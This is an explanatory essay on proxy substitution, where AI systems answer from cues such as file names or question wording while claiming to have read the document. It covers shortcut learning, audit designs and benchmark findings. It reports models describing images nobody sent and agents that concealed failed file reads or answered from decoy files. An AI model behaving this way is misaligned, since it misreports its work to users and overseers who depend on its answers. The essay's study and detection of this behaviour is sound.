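# Detecting proxy substitution in AI systems: telling answers drawn from the evidence from answers drawn from cues

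## What proxy substitution is and why a correct answer can hide it

Proxy substitution happens when an AI system that should answer from a document, image or dataset instead answers from surrounding cues, such as a file name or the wording of the question, and presents the answer as if it came from the material. It matters most when people use AI systems to read for them, because they often have only the answer to judge by.

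Suppose a user attaches a file named "2025_Q3_revenue_decline.pdf" and asks whether revenue fell and by how much. Without reading the body of the file, the system replies that, according to the report, revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply is correct, but it isn't evidence that the system read the body, because the words "revenue_decline" in the name were enough to produce it. The name doesn't include the size of the fall, so if the company hasn't published its results elsewhere, the system can get that figure only from the body.

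A correct "it fell" is weak evidence that the system read the file, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that file names like this one match their contents 95% of the time. A system that reads the body always gets the direction right, and one that relies on the name gets it right 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the system read the file by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which raises an observer's confidence from 50% to only 51%. Ten correct answers on ten such files raise it to about 63%. Now suppose that a system that guesses the percentage change gets it right, to one decimal place, once in fifty tries. A single correct percentage then multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the observer's confidence from 50% to 98%.

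Guessing from a file name is harmless when the reply discloses the guess, as in "I could not open the file, but its name suggests a fall." The original reply relied on the same file name, but it is a case of proxy substitution because it included the phrase "according to the report".

### Required material, cues and prior knowledge

The user in the example has set a grounded question-answering task, where a true answer is not enough unless the supplied material supports it. The required material is whatever the task says the answer must come from, here the body of the PDF. A cue is anything else the system receives that correlates with the answer. Prior knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without being given any material. Models often combine cues with prior knowledge. For example, the file name supplies "Q3" and "decline", and a model that has learned from thousands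 of quarterly reports can turn those words into a fluent paragraph about weaker demand. By contrast, evidence use means that the answer depends on the relevant content of the required material, so changing that content would change the answer.

Many systems fetch their own material. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component (the retriever) picks passages from a collection, and a language model (the reader) then answers from them. Cues can affect which passages the retriever picks and what the reader writes.

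When a model doesn't read the body of a document, the reason is often mundane. For example, a scanned or faxed PDF has no text layer, so ordinary text extraction returns nothing, but the model still receives the file name. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system at a Japanese university hospital that was designed to address this problem. The software sends pages without a text layer to the model as images. For other attachments, it puts the full text in the model's context if it fits. Otherwise, it includes none of the text, and the model must work through the file with tools. The designers chose not to provide only the passages found by a search, because the model might then answer as if it had read the whole document.

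### Kinds of cue

Almost anything attached to a document can serve as a cue. The commonest kinds, with an example of each:

- File name or path. In *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection* (2026), a test of whether general-purpose models can spot brief flashes of radio waves from space, the experimenters gave every image a name like "sample_000000.png" and a neutral folder. A path containing "FRB" or "NOISE" would have given the class away.
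- Title. A medical paper with the title "Drug X does not shorten hospital stays" has already answered the likeliest question about it.
- Date. A lease dated April 2020 invites the guess that it has a clause about the pandemic.
- Author. A memo from a company's head of litigation is probably about a lawsuit.
- Dataset name. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that merely mentioning the name of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) raised models' accuracy on it significantly.
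- Question wording. *Chimera* (2025) compared models' answers about diagrams with their answers when a blank image stood in for the diagram. Models of the Qwen family relied strongly on the language of the question.
- Answer options. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical image questions, found that the question and its multiple-choice options together gave models a strong route to the answer without the image.
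- Length. A two-line radiology report more probably describes a normal scan than a complicated one.

A cue can predict the answer even if a given model did not use it. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) makes this point about cue-only baselines, which measure how accurate a predictor can be when it sees only the cues. The score sets a lower limit on how much information the cues carry, but it doesn't show whether a particular model uses that information. A model that does react to a cue may still not understand it. *PragMatch* (2026), in its review of recent work, repeats the concern that models may respond to a cue's presence rather than its meaning. If so, a file named "no_revenue_decline.pdf" could also lead a model to answer "it fell".

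Cues also have a proper use in finding evidence. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on an archive of scanned financial records, agents (AI systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools) typically located a volume by its file name and handed it to a document reader within a minute. They used the name to decide where to look, but still had to get the answer from the page. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports a similar division in retrieval-augmented generation. Adding each source paper's title to its paragraphs in the search index greatly improved the retrieval of evidence, and answers improved with it. The model that wrote the answers received no extra titles, so the gain came from better passages. In *Can We Find Documents in Web Archives without Knowing their Contents?* (2017), Vo, Tran and colleagues ranked archived pages by their addresses, links and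 file headers alone, with surprisingly good results.

The same information becomes a problem when it also reaches the component that writes the answer. Cloudflare's *View custom metadata in responses and guide AI-search with context in AutoRAG* (2025), a documentation page for a retrieval product, tells developers how to attach a document summary or web address that the language model receives with each passage. This can help the model interpret the passage, but a good summary can also answer the question by itself. Some products use a cue as a fallback by design. RChilli's *What should we do when the parser picks a candidate name*, a help page from a company that makes résumé-reading software, explains that in a few edge cases an algorithm may take the candidate's name from the file name when it cannot reliably extract one from the text. This is sensible, but unless the output marks it,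 a recruiter cannot tell whether the name came from the résumé's text or its file name.

### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

The best-known case is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s as an animal that could count, read and tell musical notes apart, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans got 90 to 100% of questions right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner did not. Pfungst then fitted large blinders, and Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. As far as Pfungst could determine, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to be counting.

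Earlier tests had misled several observers because they hid the cue badly. When Hans wore smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell in over a third of the trials whether the horse had seen the questioner, and Hans did well in those trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans had not seen the questioner, so the horse appeared not to need visual signs.

A century later, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a machine counterpart. They examined a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, that had excellent test accuracy on a standard photo collection. Tracing its decisions back to the pixels behind them showed that, for certain horse pictures, it relied mostly on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed among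 nearly 10,000 images. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network with similarly high accuracy on the same collection relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. Because the tag was part of the image file, "required material" has to mean the relevant content (here, the horse), not every pixel in the file.

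Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, had found the same problem in medicine, where the cue was the hospital. In their data, 34.2% of chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Ranking the scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. A neural network trained on scans from both sources reached 0.931 on new scans from those sources, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana University.

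Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it did so correctly for more than 99.9% of scans from the two main sources, which shows the cue was available. An experiment in which the researchers set the pneumonia rates themselves gives better evidence that networks used it. When the rates at the two hospitals were equal, performance held up on the outside scans from Indiana. When they differed tenfold, performance improved on scans from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The researchers say they could not fully assess how else the hospitals differed.

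*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups such cases under the term "shortcuts", which it defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the two shapes always occupy different corners. Shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and position would each be enough to classify every picture correctly, so a test set drawn in the same way as the training set cannot show which one the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes, they found that the network had learned position. Similarly, if the file name of every financial report in a test matches its contents, the test cannot show whether a system read the reports or relied on the file names.

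Proxy substitution persists in larger models. *Chimera* found that larger models were slightly less prone to answer from wording alone. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) reviews work on image backgrounds and concludes that scale alone is not enough to eliminate background bias.

Language models can also use cues they have never seen before. The horse tag was useful only because one photo collection happened to pair it with horses, but any model that knows the words in a descriptive file name can use them to guess what the file contains. Willison (2023) showed this in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, when ChatGPT could not yet open web pages. He made up addresses for news articles and asked ChatGPT to summarize them. One address, dated March 2023, described Taylor Swift arguing for science education. ChatGPT refused to summarize the article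 because, it said, the date was in the future. When he changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT gave a confident summary, though the article had never existed.

### Hallucination, contamination and deception

Hallucination is the nearest familiar term, and it usually implies error. Law360's *Attys Beware* quotes an OpenAI paper's description of "plausible yet incorrect statements" from models that guess when uncertain. "Revenue fell" is plausible and correct, so a check for false statements would not catch it. A hallucination also need not follow any cue. Hallucination and proxy substitution can occur in the same reply. If the system had added "by 7.2%" with no basis, it would have taken the direction from the file name and invented the number. Asadi and colleagues make a related distinction in their work on answers about absent images. They use hallucination to mean filling in unsupported details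 within a valid situation, such as an invented citation in a real essay, whereas a model that describes an image nobody supplied is wrong about the situation itself.

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data, so a model can get even the specifics right from prior knowledge. If the quarterly report had been in the training data, a correct percentage would no longer show that the system had opened the file. Asadi and colleagues tried to separate contamination from cues. They took a small text-only model, released a year before a chest X-ray benchmark, and trained it on the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the frontier models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model was released before the benchmark, it is unlikely to have memorised the test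 answers, so it probably relied on patterns in the questions.

Whether proxy substitution counts as deception depends on whether deception requires intent. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents questions about an attached file and disabled every tool that could read it. Across 11 models, the agents failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. In another task, the agents could not open the requested file, but the same folder contained a readable file with a similar name. On average, they answered from this decoy without saying so 53.6% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this behavior "agentic upward deception" if the final report makes the task look more successful than the record of the agent's actions does, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

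Calling this deliberate deception would require at least some evidence that the system registered the missing material and aimed to make the user believe it was there. A few of the logs provide part of that evidence. One agent recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose. Yet Guo and colleagues suggest that the behaviour can arise without any aim to deceive, from training that rewards complete-looking answers and from error messages that agents treat as minor. One of their follow-up tests fits this explanation. When they dropped the demand for a fixed answer format, such as picking one of several options, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and by less for the two others they tried. The revenue file provides even less evidence of deception, since the reply alone does not show whether the system registered that the body was missing.

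"Proxy substitution" is not an established term, so a search for it will miss most of the relevant research. Geirhos and colleagues list "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect" among the older names for shortcut learning, and note that comparative psychologists use the term "unintended cue learning". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this vocabulary, notes that researchers have seldom defined Clever Hans behaviour formally and treats it as a kind of shortcut. More recent studies use "mirage reasoning", "knowledge conflict", "citation faithfulness" or "leakage", depending on the task. None of these terms means quite the same thing. For example, a classifier that sorts X-rays by hospital has taken a shortcut, but it doesn't state where its answer came from, as the system that replied "according to the report" did.

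## What it means for an answer to depend on the evidence

An answer depends on the evidence if it would change when the relevant content changes, so testing for this takes at least two versions of a document. Suppose a report shows that revenue fell, and its file name contains "revenue_decline". A second version has the same file name, but its figures are edited so that revenue rises. The system used the evidence if it answers "fell" for the first version and "rose" for the second. A system that relied on the file name would answer "fell" for both.

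The edit has to change relevant content. A system whose answer changed whenever someone altered the letterhead would be sensitive to the document without using the evidence in it. *Evidence-RL* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, similarly distinguishes "coarse visual dependence" from "counterfactual evidence dependence". It tests whether the answer depends more on the region that supposedly holds the evidence than on matched regions that do not. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) warns that training an agent to be sensitive to whatever it retrieves can reinforce its dependence on unhelpful passages and make its results worse. A good test therefore pairs an edit that should change the answer with a comparable edit that should not.

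### Proxies in privacy and discrimination research

Privacy researchers had already tried to define what it means for a program to use a stand-in. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) start with the example of Target, a retailer criticized in 2012 for using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant and then marketing baby items to them. A rule against using pregnancy status would achieve little if the retailer could use purchases of prenatal vitamins instead. Datta and colleagues therefore say that a program makes "proxy use" of a protected attribute when the result of some intermediate step is strongly associated with the attribute and also influences the program's output.

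They measure both on a scale from 0 to 1. The association between a step's result X and an attribute Z is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals 1 when each variable determines the other and 0 when they are independent. For file names that match their contents 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, d is about 0.55 if rises and falls are equally common. Influence is the probability that the output changes when the step's result is swapped for the result from another randomly chosen case and everything else stays the same. A system that simply repeats the direction in the file name scores 0.5, because half of the swaps bring in the same direction. A system that ignores the name scores 0, however well the name predicts the answer. In these terms, a cue-only baseline measures something like association, and a test that changes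 the cue measures influence.

In one of their examples, a retailer sends baby advertisements to customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy. It also sends them to people who are not pregnant and rarely look at advertisements, so that receiving one no longer correlates with pregnancy. An auditor who looked only at who received the advertisements would not detect the proxy, although the retailer was still selecting customers by a predictor of pregnancy.

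Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on how a program maps inputs to outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. One requirement is that adding an input the program ignores should not change the verdict. They instead examine the steps in the program's code, which is feasible for decision trees and linear models, but a language model has no comparable readable steps. Evidence use is a less demanding standard because it concerns only whether the answer depends on the body, regardless of which internal step is responsible.

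Their definition needs adapting because the retailer must not use pregnancy status, whereas the system must use the body of the report. Datta and colleagues also deliberately treat direct use of an attribute and use through a stand-in alike. A system that read "revenue fell" in the body and one that read "decline" in the report's name would both count as using the direction of revenue. Grounded question answering needs a definition that distinguishes between them.

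Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the definitions in this literature and describes one relationship that is closer to proxy substitution. A proxy substitutes for a target if the model uses the proxy because it does not use the target. For example, a system might rely on a file's name because it has not read the body. Tschantz discusses a test that compares a model that has access to the target with one that does not. If the model with access relies less on the proxy, the proxy was standing in for the target. If both models rely on the proxy equally, that reliance has another cause.

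Tschantz also helps to identify the proxy. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals the user's sex, but not vice versa. On Datta and colleagues' two-way measure, the proxy is the locker room, which can be inferred from the number. Similarly, the proxy for the direction of revenue is the word "decline" in "2025_Q3_revenue_decline.pdf", not the whole filename. A tester who renames the file "report_17.pdf" also removes the year and quarter, and so cannot tell which part of the name mattered.

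### Hard cases

Suppose that the name and the body both report a fall, so that either would have been enough to produce the reply. Four kinds of system would answer this file identically:

| How the system answers | Name and body both say "fell" | Only the body changes to "rose" | Only the name changes to "rose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the body | fell | rose | fell |
| Follows the name | fell | fell | rose |
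| Reports a fall if either says so | fell | fell | fell |
| Reports a fall only if both say so | fell | rose | rose |

The system that reports a fall if either the file's name or its body indicates one is an awkward case. It reads the body, yet changing either the name or the body alone does not affect its answer. Under the definition, its answer to the original file does not count as evidence use. That seems right, because with that name it would have reported a fall whatever the body said. It would also pass a cue test, since changing only the name makes no difference. If the tester gives the file a neutral name and then changes the body, the answer changes too, which shows that the system can read the body.

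Statistical methods cannot always identify which of two equally good predictors is the proxy. Tschantz gives the example of ridge regression, which tends to spread weight across inputs. It may give two such predictors a weight of 0.5 each when it has both, but a weight of 1 to either one alone. Either can then look like a proxy for the other, depending on where an auditor starts. Tschantz concludes that the auditor needs domain knowledge to tell which is the proxy. In grounded question answering, the task specifies where the answer must come from, which determines which predictor is the proxy.

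Suppose a system guesses "fell" from the name and opens the body only to confirm the guess. Its answer still depends on the body if a body that reported a rise would have changed it, just as a doctor who already suspects a fracture can still rely on the X-ray. But a check can be too weak to make the answer depend on the body. A system that only searches the report for the word "decline" might find "a decline in shipping costs" and keep its guess even if the body reports a rise.

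A system may also be able to state what is in the body without basing its answer on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how models weigh sources, separately measures whether a model can identify a cue and how strongly the cue affects its choice. For example, a model may identify which source has the better record but barely change its decision when the two records are swapped. Similarly, a system could quote the sentence that reports a rise in revenue and still conclude that revenue fell.

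A system may also read the body of a report and have good reason to distrust it. Suppose the text says that revenue rose, but the table beneath it shows revenue falling from $4.1 billion to $3.9 billion. A system that replies "the text reports a rise, but the table shows a fall of about 5%" is using the evidence well, even though it contradicts a sentence in the report. If someone corrected the table to show a rise, the system should drop the objection, and if it didn't, it would be relying on something other than the table.

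The reason for distrust can also lie outside the document, such as in the source's record of past errors. *What Counts as Evidence?* includes source history among the factors that can bear on a judgment. When conflicting evidence remains unresolved, the paper sets no single correct answer and measures how choices change between matched conditions. In grounded question answering, the reply must also disclose any departure from the source. If a system infers from prior knowledge that revenue must have fallen, and writes "according to the report, revenue fell" when the report shows an increase, that is proxy substitution even if the report is wrong and revenue did fall.

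The same information can be required material for one question and a cue for another. If the user asks "Who does this memo name as its author?", the author line is the required material, and the system should answer from it. The date in a file's properties is the required material for "When did someone last save this contract?", but it is only a cue to when the parties signed the contract.

Measuring influence does not show which uses are legitimate. Datta and colleagues leave that judgment to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a human expert who reviews each proxy use their algorithm finds. In credit decisions, for example, the expert might forbid proxies for health but make an exception for income and expenses, which bear directly on creditworthiness. The equivalent in a document test is to write down which material each question requires before running the system.

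In a system that uses retrieval, a cue can change the answer without reaching the component that writes it (the reader). If renaming a file moves it down the search results, the reader receives different passages and may answer differently. Tschantz distinguishes influence, measured with the other inputs held fixed, from total effect, measured with those inputs free to change in response. Supplying the same passages under both file names measures the name's influence on the reader, while rerunning the search measures its total effect, which can be large even if the reader relied entirely on the passages.

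### How much reliance is warranted

A cue can also deserve some weight, and the question is then how much. Wu and Xiao (2026) measured this for four language models in *Proxy Reliance in Large Language Model Decisions Is Uncalibrated to Predictive Evidence*. The models chose which of two simulated patients to treat first. Each patient was described by 6, 12 or 18 numbers. Two-thirds were legitimate indicators of the patient's risk, and the rest were proxies that correlated with a protected attribute that the models never saw.

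Because Wu and Xiao had generated the patients, they could flip one patient's protected attribute, let the change affect only the proxies, and measure how much the model's probability of choosing that patient changed. They could also calculate how large this effect would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information. The model's reliance on the proxies is warranted if its effect matches the ideal one. It over-relies on them if its effect is larger and under-relies on them if it is smaller.

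Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed all three patterns. When the proxies added no information about risk, the warranted effect was zero, but the model's was 11.1, 19.7 and 14.6 percentage points for patients described by 6, 12 and 18 numbers. When the proxies helped predict risk, its reliance was statistically indistinguishable from the warranted level with 6 or 18 numbers and 7.1 points too high with 12. When Wu and Xiao renamed those useful proxies with neighbourhood and occupation terms, its reliance fell to between 9.6 and 12.1 points below the warranted level. A test that measured only whether the proxies changed the model's choices could not have distinguished warranted reliance from over-reliance.

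The models barely adjusted to how informative the proxies were. Wu and Xiao varied this over four levels and gave the models 80 labelled examples at each level. An ideal learner with the same examples would have raised its reliance on the proxies from 0 to 23 points. Plotting a model's reliance against the ideal learner's would give a slope of 1 if the model adjusted as much as the ideal learner. The actual slopes ran from −0.08 to 0.15. Every confidence interval excluded 1 and included 0, but some were wide enough to allow weak adjustment.

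Accuracy was a poor guide to reliance. When Wu and Xiao cut the number of examples from 80 to 12, reliance fell by 14.6 points with no statistically detectable change in accuracy. The proxies had no measurable effect in two earlier designs that made the task easier, either by spelling out the scoring rule in the prompt or by comparing patients with very different risks. This suggests that document tests should include questions that take some work to answer. A system might read the body when the answer is in the first line, but use the file name when the answer is in a footnote on page 40.

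The size of these effects may not carry over to reading documents, since the patients were simulated and ranking them is a different task, but the idea of warranted reliance does. A file name deserves almost no weight when the body is legible and trustworthy, and more when the body is hard to read. Suppose a blurred scan appears to report a rise, with an 80% chance that the system has read it correctly, while the file name contains the word "decline", and file names of this kind are right 95% of the time. If the two sources err independently, and rises and falls are equally common, the odds of a fall are 19 to 4, a probability of 83%.

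If only accuracy matters, the best answer is "fell". But the system still has to say that the scan is hard to read and that the answer comes mainly from the file name. Wu and Xiao similarly caution that their standard covers only what the statistics support, so reliance that meets it may still be illegal or unjust.

### Separating availability from guessing

A system can also get questions right when the evidence never reaches it in readable form. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *ViewCraft*, a method for improving what a model sees and how it reads it, separate these answers from the rest. Let E mean that the required evidence is selected and legible. Then

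P(correct) = P(E) × P(correct | E) + P(not E) × P(correct | not E).

To estimate the last probability, Xu and colleagues took 64 video questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the frames with frames from another film. The model still got 12 right, or 19%. It never abstained or pointed out that the film did not match the question.

Suppose that the evidence is available for 70% of questions and that the system answers 80% of those correctly. If it answers the other 30% correctly at the wrong-film rate of 19%, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.617. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 62 right, about 6 of them without the evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the wrong-film rate is 11% to 30%, which would put overall accuracy between 59% and 65%.

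The wrong-film rate is only a rough estimate of guessing. Xu and colleagues used questions that the model had already answered correctly, which may be easier to guess than most. Frames from another film may also mislead a model in ways that missing frames would not.

The decomposition separates the availability of evidence from success without it, but it does not show whether the system used the evidence it had. P(correct | E) counts every correct answer on questions with available evidence, however the system reached it. Suppose the system is always right when it reads the evidence and otherwise guesses with 19% accuracy. To reach 80% accuracy overall, it must read the evidence about 75% of the time, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.19 ≈ 0.80. If informative file names raise the accuracy of its guesses to 75%, it can reach the same 80% by reading the evidence only 20% of the time, since 0.20 + 0.80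 × 0.75 = 0.80.

### An invented audit

An auditor can distinguish these two systems by varying the file name as well as the body. In this invented example, the auditor asks a system the same 200 questions under five conditions. A misleading name points to the wrong answer, and the auditor marks a reply correct only if it matches the body.

| What the system receives | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 200 |
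|---|---|---|
| Body and informative name | 90% | 180 |
| Body and neutral name | 84% | 168 |
| Body and misleading name | 61% | 122 |
| Informative name alone | 55% | 110 |
| Neither | 30% | 60 |

Without the body, an informative name raises accuracy by 25 points (from 30 to 55). With the body, it adds only 6 points over a neutral name (from 84 to 90). The body adds 54 points when the name is no help (from 30 to 84) and 35 when the name is informative (from 55 to 90). The system often goes by the name even when it has the body, since a misleading name then lowers accuracy by 23 points compared with a neutral name and by 29 compared with an informative one. Without the misleading-name test, the results might suggest that the system relies on the body and uses the name mainly when the body is missing, much as in Tschantz's account of substitution.

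This does not show up in the 6-point gap because an informative name and a correct reading of the body give the same answer. The name can improve the score only on the 32 questions that the system gets wrong with a neutral name. The system could copy an informative name without reading the body and still be right on the other 168, but copying a misleading name would produce an error.

We can roughly estimate how often this happens with a simple model. We assume that each answer follows either the name or the body, and that the system follows the name on the same questions whether the name is informative or misleading. We also assume that following an informative name always gives the right answer and following a misleading one always gives the wrong answer. The system then follows the name on 90 − 61 = 29% of the questions, or 58. It gets 122 of the other 142 right, or 86%, close to its 84%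 with neutral names. At that rate, it would have got about 50 of the 58 right by reading the body, so following an informative name gained it only about 8 correct answers.

We can estimate how often the name could supply the answer from the conditions without the body. With neither source, the system gets 140 questions wrong. Adding an informative name produces a net gain of 50 correct answers, or 36% of those 140. If the name could supply the answer to the same share of all 200 questions, it could do so for about 71. On this estimate, the system followed the name on 58 of the 71 questions where it could, despite having the body.

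Real systems will not fit this model exactly. For example, a system that notices the conflict might ask whether the user attached the wrong file. Counting that reply as an error would overstate the system's reliance on the name, so the auditor should count such replies and abstentions separately.

### Comparing paired answers

Because every condition uses the same 200 questions, the auditor can compare the results question by question. Only questions that the system gets right in one condition and wrong in the other count towards the difference. The gap of 12 correct answers between informative and neutral names could come from 16 questions that the system got right only with the informative name and 4 that it got right only with the neutral one. If the name made no difference, each of these 20 questions would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this uneven would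 occur with a probability of about 0.012 (exact McNemar's test).

The same gap could also come from a split of 26 to 14, which has a probability of about 0.08 and is much weaker evidence. The accuracy figures are identical in both cases, so an audit should also report the two counts. The evidence that the misleading name has an effect is strong whatever the split. The system gets 46 fewer questions right with that name than with a neutral one, and even in the least favourable case, in which it loses 78 correct answers and gains 32, the probability is below 0.0001.

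McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent. If the 200 questions come from only 20 reports, one misleading file name could make ten answers wrong at once, and the test would overstate the evidence. Xu and colleagues avoid this by treating each film, form or slide deck as a unit. Their permutation tests swap the results of whole units between the two methods 10,000 times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. They also resample whole units to calculate confidence intervals. Wu and Xiao showed the models each pair of patients in both orders, and because the two answers about a pair are not independent, they resampled pairs rather than single answers.

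Auditors who make many comparisons will find some apparent effects by chance. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Xu and colleagues' method beat direct use of the model on all eight of their benchmarks. If the method made no difference, the probability of all eight favoring the same side would be only 0.008. After the Holm correction, however, the improvement was statistically significant on only two individual benchmarks.

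Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In one of Wu and Xiao's experiments, reversing the order of the two patients changed the choice in at least 18.7% of pairs for three of the four models, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimises randomness. An auditor can estimate how often this happens by repeating the test unchanged and by making an irrelevant edit to the body. If 10% of answers change after an edit to the letterhead, the same rate after an edit to the revenue figures is no evidence that the system read them. When replies vary from run to run, the auditor should ask each question several times and compare how often each answer appears.

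## Tests that remove the required material

In a removal test, the tester asks a system the same question but withholds the required material. For the revenue report, the tester would send the question and the name "2025_Q3_revenue_decline.pdf" but not the file. The tester can then record whether the system says that the file is missing and, if it answers anyway, how often it is right. Its accuracy over many such questions shows how often it can answer correctly from the cues and its prior knowledge alone.

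### Question-only and hypothesis-only baselines

Early removal tests recorded only accuracy, because most models of the time chose from a fixed list of answers and had no way to abstain. In natural language inference, for example, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Around 2018, several research groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. On some popular datasets, these classifiers did much better than guessing, even though the right answer depends on how the two sentences relate. The people who wrote the hypotheses had often contradicted a premise by adding a word such as "not" or "nobody", and a classifier could learn that pattern without seeing a premise.

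Question-only baselines applied the same idea to questions about photographs. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model can usually name a banana's colour correctly without the picture.

In both cases, researchers trained a separate model on the cues, so the result was about the dataset, not any system that people used. Researchers can run the removal test on a current AI model without retraining it, and the model can answer that something is missing.

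### Answers about images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues built such a test, Phantom-0, to study how models answer questions about absent images. It consists of 200 questions about images that are not supplied, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite views. The researchers sent each question as plain text, without instructions or any hint that something was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The "mirage rate" is the share of replies that did neither.

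Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average. When asked how many people were in a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro answered ninety-eight. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with convincing anatomical detail. The models inferred from the wording what kind of picture to expect and made up its contents.

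The judging rule could have made the mirage rate too high or too low. If a model replies "this might be melanoma, so see a doctor" without disclosing that there was no picture, the reply counts as uncertain, not as a mirage. If a model declines to give a diagnosis for safety reasons and doesn't mention the image, the reply could count as a mirage even though the model described nothing. The sample is also small. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 60% is about 7 points, and ten questions per category are too few to compare categories.

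The rates rose further, to between 90% and 100% for most models, when the prompt included a common evaluation instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". This instruction is supposed to keep a model close to the evidence, but it also implies that visual evidence is present.

The models reported missing images more often in their chat apps than through their APIs. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have extra safeguards. Adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the message raised the apps' mirage rates close to those of the APIs. A failed upload can produce a similar input, because the message may list an attachment whose contents never arrived.

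The researchers used this wording to ask Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often, including heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent treatment. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, found similar behaviour in newer models and showed that a cue can determine which disease they name. He gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a description of a patient but no image. Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every reply about a 65-year-old white man's mole. For a 32-year-old Black woman's chest X-ray, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and gave her demographics as part of the reason.

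Some of the replies Vohra collected had text noting that the image was missing but still listed a disease in the diagnosis field. A doctor who read the whole reply would see this warning, but software that copied only the diagnosis into a patient's record would omit it. A removal test therefore has to check every part of the output that someone might use.

### Accuracy without the images

Phantom-0 has no answer key, so Asadi and colleagues used six existing benchmarks, three medical and three general, to measure how often models are right without the images. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the "mirage score". On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

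These results are weak evidence about honesty. The prompts for five of the six benchmarks included the instruction that the model "MUST select exactly one answer", and the sixth required an answer of one to three words. A model that followed these instructions could not object that the image was missing. The scores are better read as a measure of how far the questions can be answered from cues and prior knowledge.

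Even as a measure of cues, the mirage score is too high, because it gives credit for luck. Suppose a model gets 80% of yes/no questions right with the images and flips a coin without them. It keeps 50/80, or 62.5%, of its accuracy, although the cues told it nothing. One of the six benchmarks, a radiology test called VQA-RAD, consists entirely of yes/no questions in the version that the researchers used. A fairer score subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, *c*, from both numbers:

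corrected score = (accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*).

Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to calculate this for three models on three benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects). They describe the first two as having five options per question and the third as having four, so *c* is 20% for the first two and 25% for the third. Each cell shows the original score, then the corrected one.

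| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71% → 57% | 67% → 52% | 63% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% → 57% | 75% → 64% | 73% → 57% |
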